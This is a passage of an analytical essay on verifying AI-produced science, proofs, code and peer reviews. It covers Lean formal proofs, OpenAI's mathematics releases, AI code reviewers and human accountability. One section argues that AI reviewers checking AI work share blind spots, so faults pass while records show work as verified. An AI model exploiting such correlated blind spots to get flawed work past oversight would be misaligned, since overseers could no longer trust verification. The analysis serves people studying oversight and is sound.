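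Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each claimed compound and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged automated Rietveld refinement unreliable. They also thought that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

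Suppose theory predicts a new compound in which zinc and magnesium atoms take alternating positions. In a real sample, the two metals may be scattered at random over the same positions. The two versions have the same chemical formula and their strongest diffraction peaks can be almost identical, but the ordered one has a few extra weak peaks, which a specialist would look for. A program that checks only whether the predicted structure fits fairly well can report a new compound when the sample is a known one.

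The critics worked from data the A-Lab team had published, so they didn't have to repeat the experiments. Even so, the check needed several experts in solid-state chemistry, and it appeared more than three months after the original paper. If one specialist needed a working day per compound (a figure made up for illustration), checking all 41 would take more than twice as long as the robots took to make them.

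Ceder replied that a person could do a better refinement and that the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The critique concerns the automated step for deciding whether the robots had made anything new, not their ability to mix and heat powders without help.

### Data that outsiders could not see

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper claimed that after a large American company gave its materials scientists an AI tool, they discovered more materials and spent less of their time thinking up candidates and more of it judging the ones the AI proposed. This would have been unusually direct evidence that faster production leads experts to check more. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

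The paper didn't name the company, and outsiders couldn't examine the data, so readers could check whether the conclusions followed from the tables but not whether the tables described real scientists. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist with experience in materials research took doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025, and they alerted MIT. That May, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research. It gave no details, citing student privacy.

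Therefore, neither the paper's numbers nor MIT's rejection of the paper is evidence about whether AI moves scientists' time towards checking, and the question remains open.

### Experiments that ran but did not answer the question

A paper can also have real data and working code and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model trained to analyse tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and more for computing. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper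 as a conference reviewer would.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software around the agent, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly, but did none of the engineering. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Both agents stopped exploring too soon. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

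Running the code would not have exposed these faults, although it was the check that scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey mentioned most. The agents had supplied code to reproduce every result, and rerunning it would have produced the same numbers. Kirgis and colleagues also searched the agents' records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Readers could see what was wrong only if they knew which experiments would have settled the question.

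That knowledge takes time to acquire and apply. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes experts days, which is one reason they studied only two papers. Bad writing added to the work. Nguyen could not quickly tell what mattered, and the other grader, David Africa, wrote that heavy hedging often hid what the agent had done.

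The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were bad, so it is also unclear how the graders would have treated a good one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### How a computer checks a proof

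A reader has everything needed to check a mathematical proof, because the proof doesn't depend on a physical sample or a company's records. But checking it can still be slow. When OpenAI entered a challenge for AI-written proofs in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

A formal proof replaces part of that review with a program called a proof assistant. Lean is the one that OpenAI uses. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The work goes in five steps:

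1. Someone defines the terms. A whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Someone states the theorem in the same language. If a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. A person or an AI writes the proof. Since a = 2i and b = 2j, a + b = 2i + 2j = 2(i + j).
4. The proof assistant expands this into elementary steps, such as replacing a with 2i.
5. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

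Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof in step 3 or the large, complicated software in step 4, because the kernel should reject the result if either makes a mistake. People do have to trust the kernel and the axioms, the basic assumptions the proof starts from. A dishonest or careless author could add a convenient axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so this is quick to check.

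The kernel can't check whether steps 1 and 2 match what people meant. Suppose the definition of "even" accidentally allowed k to be any real number. Then every number would be even, including 7, which is 2 × 3.5. The kernel would accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would be worthless, and only someone who read the definition would notice.

Mistakes in formal statements are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, encourages people to report and correct them. The danger may be greater when an AI system searches for any proof that Lean's kernel will accept, because a misstated problem is sometimes much easier than the intended one.

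### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that combined about 300 pages of mathematics with large computer calculations.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the mathematical part in 2005.

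Hales wasn't satisfied with 99% certainty, and in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. He expected it to take 20 years of work. He and 21 colleagues finished the proof in August 2014 and described it in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). Computers needed about 5,000 processor hours to check one set of inequalities. Hales and his collaborators also found and corrected mistakes in the original text.

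After all that, a reader who trusts the proof assistants mainly has to check the statement. It concerns balls of radius 1, so their centres must be at least 2 apart. For every such packing, the theorem states that there is a number c for which

N(r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr² for every r ≥ 1,

where N(r) is the number of centres within distance r of a fixed point.

Simple arithmetic shows that this is Kepler's claim. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the region of radius r has volume 4πr³/3, so the balls fill about N(r)/r³ of the region. By the theorem, this is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, so the bound approaches π/√18, or about 74%. The cr² term also allows for balls that stick out at the edge.

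A small slip in the definitions could have made the theorem trivial. If "packing" had meant only a finite set of balls, c = 1,000 would always work for 1,000 balls, however densely they were packed.

A mathematician can check the statement in minutes or hours, while the referees took four years. But the people who produced the formal proof spent far more effort than the referees had, so formal proof saved work overall only if very many people needed to rely on the result, or if nobody could check it in any other way.

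### The Navier–Stokes proof

AI has greatly reduced the work of translating proofs into formal language. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) adds that the records of the formal proofs give a running time of one week.

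A month later, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by OpenAI's system that the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down in finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for roughly 90 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another AI model then formalised it in 17 hours. Hales's project had taken 11 years. The two proofs differ too much for an exact comparison, and proof assistants had improved in the meantime, but the reduction in time is huge.

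With the Lean proof, readers don't have to verify every inference in the 166-page manuscript, but they still have to compare the formal statement with the Clay problem, because small differences matter. OpenAI had started its effort after hearing that two researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a related problem. It learned only after finishing that their result concerned the Euler equations with an outside force. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, the friction within a fluid, so a proof that a flow breaks down under them doesn't settle the question for Navier–Stokes. A reader of the Lean version has to confirm that the formal statement includes viscosity and that the fluid starts out smooth and with finite energy.

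In the days after the announcement, the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof and nobody had independently verified it. By September 22, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was technically correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it needed serious rewriting.

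*Slopocalypse*, a blog post from October, suggests that the Lean check of this formal proof may not be trustworthy, but gives no reason. A specific objection would have to identify a fault in the kernel, the axioms, the definitions or the statement, all of which are much shorter than the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each published result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean by late November. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without these proofs might contain errors.

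OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the wrong sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's November article, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

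None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, as the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. This fits the idea that formal proof catches such errors, but it is weak statistical evidence. A single mistake caused all three withdrawals, and a mistake occurring at random would have been among the unformalised results more than half the time. The better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalised results is that Lean's kernel would reject a step with a wrong sign.

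thezvi also argues that the model's own checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had turned up. How much this shows depends on how many manuscripts people have read closely. Suppose 40 results are wrong and experts have so far read a tenth of all the results with enough care to notice. They would have found only about four errors.

Early readers mostly sampled the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts linked to number theory, his speciality. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed even by the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages.

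The writing puts some readers off before they reach the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

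Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures help readers judge how far to trust an unformalised success, because when most attempts fail, even a check that rarely makes a mistake can leave many wrong results among those it passes. Suppose the model correctly solved 400 of the 4,000 problems, and internal checks wrongly passed 2% of the 3,600 failed attempts. Then 72 of the 472 accepted results, or about 15%, would be wrong. If the model had attempted only 800 problems and solved the same 400, the same checks would have passed eight wrong results, or about 2% of those accepted.

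OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release the results. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group called the release the start of a process and said that people still need time to understand the work. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, which would have let mathematicians begin with the results that are easiest to check.

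### When a machine check saves people work

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much expert time formal proofs might save. Suppose an expert needs five days to check a manuscript without a formal proof, and one day to check the definitions and statement of a manuscript with one. The table applies these times to the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals. It assumes that the 42% figure for main results also holds for manuscripts, and that an expert works 240 days a year.

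| | None formalised | 42% formalised | All formalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of expert checking | 3,595 | 2,387 | 719 |
| Years of full-time work | 15 | 10 | 3 |

Formalising all the results would remove four-fifths of the work of checking that they are correct. It would still leave three years of reading, although each result took the machine about three hours on average.

The saving is largest when a long proof has a short statement in familiar terms. One of the October manuscripts claims a new limit on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, with an exponent of 2.25, down from the previous record of about 2.37. A specialist can read that claim in a minute, however long the proof is. A theorem about a newly invented kind of object may need dozens of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means. If an AI system wrote the definitions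 as well as the proof, someone has to read every definition. Definitions in a shared library are safer because many people have used them and would probably have noticed any mistakes.

A formal proof also can't establish that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, corrected him. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Lean proofs of those solutions would have passed the kernel even though the solutions were already published.

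Credit is similarly difficult to check, because settling how much a proof owes to earlier work requires someone who has read both. After the ten results of August, Scientific American reported a mathematician's complaint that OpenAI's press release had overlooked two recent papers that prepared the way for one of the results. The same mathematician thought OpenAI's paper had done its best to attribute the ideas correctly.

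People who want to use a proof's method, and not just its result, have to understand the proof even if they are sure it is correct. In a letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, 25 leading mathematicians argued that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. On that view, a formal proof removes the part of refereeing that mathematicians value least. A reader who checks only the statement misses the technique that a referee learns by working through the argument line by line.

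Some projects already divide the work this way. In *Tau Ceti*, a library of formal mathematics from Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, AI systems write everything. People direct and review the plans for what to formalise, so they can focus on deciding which theorems are worth having.

Outside mathematics, a formal check can cover only the part of a discovery that people can state exactly. A proof assistant could confirm that the A-Lab's software carried out its calculations as specified, but not whether the software's candidate structures included the right one or whether the powder in the furnace was a new compound. A chemist would have to check those by looking at the peaks and perhaps measuring the sample again.

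## Whether AI reviewers relieve human reviewers

Proof assistants can't check most code or research papers, so companies and conferences are trying AI reviewers. An AI reviewer can replace a human check, as when a company merges a small change that only software has reviewed. It can also direct people to the most likely faults, as in the Swedish mammography trial, where AI determined which examinations got a second reader. But it can create work too, because people have to read its comments and quick feedback may attract more submissions.

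AI reviewers reduce human reviewers' work only if they save more time than it takes to assess their comments and review any additional changes. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of 100 changes, or 50 hours in all. An AI reviewer then leaves five comments on each change, which take two minutes each to assess, and the number of changes rises by 10%. If the reviewer still reads everything as before, the total rises to about 73 hours. It falls below 50 only if the AI reduces reading time per change by more than 42%.

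So far, researchers have found clearer evidence of added work for human reviewers than of relief. The best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in open-source code, but they miss many, and nobody has good figures on how often they raise false alarms.

### GitHub's Copilot reviewer

In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which reads a pull request, comments on particular lines and suggests changes. A human maintainer still decides whether to merge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) followed 2,591 maintainers of open-source projects, mostly written in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. Copilot reviewed pull requests for 689 of them at some point and never for the other 1,902.

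The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, like the study of the company with the doubling target. Each month's comparison group is the maintainers who had not yet used Copilot.

| Monthly measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| Requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Requests from bot accounts | +5% |
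| Lines added per human request | −14% |
| Files changed per human request | −34% |
| Lines added per bot request | +4% |

Most of the bots are simple programs that open requests by fixed rules, for example when a library needs an update. Accounts that run AI agents made 1.7% of all requests.

The added load is small in absolute terms. The researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms, so the percentages apply to the count plus one. For a maintainer with the average logged value, who reviews about 1.4 requests a month, the estimated increase is one request every four months. Comments rise from about 1.2 per request to 1.5, but that count could include Copilot's own comments, which a maintainer may be able to dismiss quickly.

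Requests from people jumped in the first month after adoption, then fell, eventually below the level in the comparison group. Requests from bots kept rising.

### Why the workload might rise

Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors see an AI reviewer as impartial and predictable, and that instant feedback makes it easier to try a change. More people then submit, and every submission still needs a maintainer's decision. They suggest the later decline may occur because people find an AI judge harsher than a human one, lose motivation and submit smaller, safer changes. They also think contributors may hand work to bots because language models tend to favour machine-made text.

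These explanations come from research in other settings, such as mental-health screening and hiring, and the GitHub data don't record anyone's motives. The explanation for the bots is the least convincing, because a program that updates libraries on a fixed rule doesn't respond to who reviews its requests. Somebody must have switched on more bots, and maintainers who adopt Copilot may be automating other parts of their projects at the same time.

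Timing could also produce some of the first-month jump. The study dates adoption from Copilot's first appearance in a maintainer's requests, which is more likely in a busy month. If each request has a 10% chance of going to Copilot, the chance that at least one does is 19% in a month with two requests and 65% in a month with ten. The researchers leave out the first request that Copilot reviewed, but the other nine in the ten-request month still count. Maintainers may also turn to Copilot because requests have started to pile up.

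As a further check, the researchers measured the share of each maintainer's requests that Copilot reviewed. The estimates are in the same direction, but the printed standard error for human requests is larger than the estimate, so the check adds little support.

Copilot may still have helped with individual requests. At any given moment, an open request from a person was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while one from a bot was about 21% less likely. But people chose which requests to send to Copilot, and a request can be merged quickly either because the author had already fixed the obvious faults or because the maintainer looked less closely. The study didn't measure hours of work or faults found.

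*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews shifted the developers' attention and led them to more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

### Feedback to referees

In 2025, the ICLR machine-learning conference tested an AI system that commented on referees' reviews instead of on the papers. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. An hour after a referee submitted one of these, the system could send comments that suggested making a vague criticism specific, pointed to a passage in the paper that answered the referee's question, or flagged a rude remark. It did not add new criticisms of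 the paper, and referees could ignore its comments.

Referees revised 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group. Selecting a review for feedback lengthened it by 14 words on average. Reviews that referees revised after feedback grew by 80 words, but conscientious referees were probably more likely to revise, so the 14-word average is a better measure of the system's effect. Referees adopted about 12,000 of the system's suggestions, or 18%.

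Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. All 100 came from referees who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the figure is weak evidence about the average review.

The feedback gave authors and referees more to read. Authors' replies to the selected reviews were 6% longer, and referees' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues regard this as a sign of engagement, which it may be. The share of papers accepted did not change significantly, and the study didn't measure how long referees worked or how many errors they found.

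### AI-written reviews

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. These reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. If three people spent ten minutes each reading each AI review, the reviews would have added about 11,500 hours of reading.

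Because every paper got an AI review, there is no comparison group to show how the reviews affected decisions or workloads. The evidence on quality comes from a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Some complained that the length of the reviews made extra work. Only 14% of the referees and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

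ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial of rules for referees' use of language models; it did not test AI-written reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares a ban with a rule that let referees use the models to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviews were 5.5–7% longer under the permissive rule, but scores and decisions hardly changed. The people supervising the referees rated reviews slightly higher under that rule in one comparison and no differently in another.

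The trial probably understates the effect of using AI, because many referees ignored the ban. In a sample of reviews by randomly assigned referees, detection software classified 52% of those under the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 65% under the permissive rule.

In a survey after the review process ended, 76% of the referees who used AI said it saved them time. This is the most direct sign in any of these studies that AI relieves reviewers, but people can misjudge how much time they save. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

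### When the reviewer misses what the writer missed

An AI reviewer can safely replace a human one only if it catches what the AI writer missed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because both may fail in the same places. In its model, AI checking gets cheaper as computing power grows, so firms can check more tasks and record more work as verified. Errors that both miss remain, and the work can drift further from what people want without the records showing it.

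The argument is theoretical, but simple arithmetic shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a writer leaves 10 of every 100 possible faults in the work, and a reviewer misses 10% of the faults it looks for. If the misses are independent, one fault gets through. If the reviewer cannot see half of the faults that the writer missed, those five get through, along with 10% of the other five, for a total of 5.5. With q as the share of the writer's missed faults that the reviewer cannot see, the number that get through is

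10 × [q + 0.1 × (1 − q)].

| Share the reviewer cannot see (q) | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 25% | 3.25 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 |

Repeating the review helps very little. If the reviewer cannot detect five of the ten faults a writer leaves, a second pass by the same reviewer cuts the average number remaining from 5.5 to 5.05, and no number of passes can bring it below five. A test on ordinary faults would also overstate this reviewer's ability, because the reviewer would find 90% of those faults but only 45% of the ones the writer leaves.

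The same problem can distort a firm's accounts. In the earlier example of the paper's waste formula, 1,000 units of AI work, 90% in line with what people want and 70% verifiable, produced 30 units of waste. If AI checkers raise the recorded verifiable share to 95%, the formula gives five. But suppose the checkers pass half of the bad work in the 250 units they cover, and the writer's output slips to 80% in line because nobody notices the errors. The real waste is then 35 units, more than the original 30.

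*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same tendency between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Neither paper gives a value of q for code review. Shared information can also cause shared errors. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on a misleading description or comment in the code, a mistake a hurried human reviewer might also make.

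### Different models, tests and people

The usual reply is that organisations can reduce the overlap by using a different model to review the work, running tests and having people check selected items. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared AI reviewers from two companies and counted how many failing programs each review fixed and how many working ones it broke.

| Writer | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken |
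|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own failures, so a model can catch some of what it missed the first time. The other company's model was a slightly better reviewer of GPT-5.5's code, with a net gain of 21 programs compared with 15 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed the stronger writer's code, it made the code worse overall. A reviewer therefore has to be good at the task as well as different from the writer.

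A failed AI review can also be mistaken for one that found no problems. In the experiment behind *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), fourteen reviews by a second model failed or produced unreadable output, and the researchers at first scored them as finding nothing. A company that made this mistake could merge unchecked code.

Tests reduce the overlap in another way, because running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on how a model reads the code. The kernel of a proof assistant does the same for the steps of a proof. But AI reviewers run little code. In the evaluation by Yang and colleagues, the best reviewer ran code in about 10% of its steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

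Human checks help most when people choose the right items. In the earlier example, 5.5 faults get through. Suppose a person finds 80% of the faults in any change they read. Reading a random 30% of the changes would leave 4.2 faults, while reading the 30% that contain 70% of the remaining faults would leave only 2.4. The AI reviewer's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which changes to read, because it reports no uncertainty about faults it fails to detect. People would do better to concentrate on large changes that mix several kinds of file, and on bugs that make sense only to someone who knows other parts of the program, because AI reviewers do worse on both.

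### How many real faults AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, the figure was 47.7%. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from one company's private code. The models could not have seen this code in training, and reviewing it more often required knowledge of the wider project.

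The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only later. It is more likely to miss the bugs that human reviewers miss, but it still finds most of them. If human reviewers catch 60 of every 100 of these bugs before merging, these rates imply the following results.

| Who reviews | Bugs missed out of 100 |
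|---|---|
| People alone | 40 |
| AI alone | 27 |
| Both | 14 |
| Both, if their misses were independent | 11 |

On these assumptions, a project that replaced its human reviewers with the AI would miss fewer bugs than before, but almost twice as many as if it kept both. The 60 is invented, and the benchmark leaves out bugs nobody has found.

A second benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), gives much lower figures. It used 174 changes whose faults were discovered only after merging. The best systems found about a third of the faults. These systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, which probably explains part of the difference. Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%.

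Biswas and colleagues had an AI system plant 783 errors in published research papers. The AAAI reviewer found 64% of them, while a model given one simple instruction found 43%. The AAAI reviewer did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Another AI judged whether each review had found the error. The study gives no figure for human referees, but they can do badly on such tests too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had inserted.

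### False alarms

Both code benchmarks contain only changes with a known bug, so they don't measure how often an AI reviewer flags sound code. The closest measure is the share of comments worth reading. AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, so about one in five wasted the reader's time. The product could score well while missing more than nine in ten of the known bugs because suggestions about style also counted as useful. These ratings are also rough. When three expert developers labelled a sample of comments from another system, pairs of them agreed only 48% to 75% of the time.

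Developers can make an AI reviewer more cautious, but it may then miss more faults. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, described this as a basic trade-off. In the second version, though, reviewers that criticised and revised their own comments found more faults and wrote a larger share of useful comments. Working with a person can also help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with the AI reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the AI alone.

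Even a low rate of false alarms can take up a lot of time when real faults are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 72% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and a person needs ten minutes to check each flag. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the AI raises 131 flags and 36 are correct, so the person spends about 36 minutes for each real fault found. If a better writer reduces the number of faulty changes to 10, only about seven of 106 flags are correct, and each real fault takes almost two and a half hours to find. The person then dismisses about 14 false alarms for every real fault, and may start dismissing flags without looking.

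## Accountability, sign-off and proof of understanding

A reviewer who has started to dismiss warnings unread can still click "approve", and the record will look the same as a careful reviewer's. Employers who want more checking therefore try to hold someone accountable for the work. In a few small experiments, people who expected to have to explain their decisions made fewer errors when using automated advice. There is much less evidence for the rules companies use, such as requiring a senior colleague's approval.

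### What a signature records

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation to do something. Liability means bearing the loss if the work is wrong. Sign-off is a recorded approval.

Suppose an AI agent changes a payroll program, a manager signs off on the change, and 300 people are underpaid. The company is liable because it has to make up the difference. But if nobody ever asks the manager why the change looked safe, the manager hasn't been held accountable for approving it. Tech Policy Press calls oversight "procedural theater" when a person is responsible on paper but relies on the machine in practice.

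Making employees liable for faults could, in principle, make a check worth as much to them as it is to their employer. But few employees could pay for a serious fault, so most rules rely on signatures and explanations instead.

### Accountability in the flight simulator

Much of the evidence comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, which Skitka wrote for NASA, describes experiments in which students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid signaled when to press a button. It failed to announce six events that needed a response, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were, so the students could check the aid with just a glance at the same screen.

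Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They still did slightly better overall, because the aid was usually right. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

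If so, giving that responsibility back to people might help. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

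Accountability helped professionals less. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already accountable for safety in their jobs, so an experimenter's demand may have added little.

Mosier and colleagues then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association among students and commercial pilots. But careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these results don't show that an employer can make people feel accountable. Pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared, which is another reason to distrust people's accounts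 of their own checking.

The effect may also depend on when people learn that they will have to explain their decisions, and who will hear the explanation. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found the greatest benefits when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, but didn't know to whom. People who know their audience may decide to please it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite earlier work in which anticipating someone else's preferences led to worse decisions. A reviewer whose manager wants a release by Friday may put more effort into defending an approval than into looking for faults.

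Most of these experiments were short. According to Wilkins, nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, so a rule that works at first could lose its effect within weeks as people get used to it.

### Orders, reminders and a second person

Telling people to check had surprisingly little effect in the simulator. In another experiment that Skitka describes, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. They told a third group that they had to check, and also explained the errors people tend to make with automation and how to avoid them.

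| Training | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", plus an explanation of common errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference, and even that group obeyed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events students missed. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

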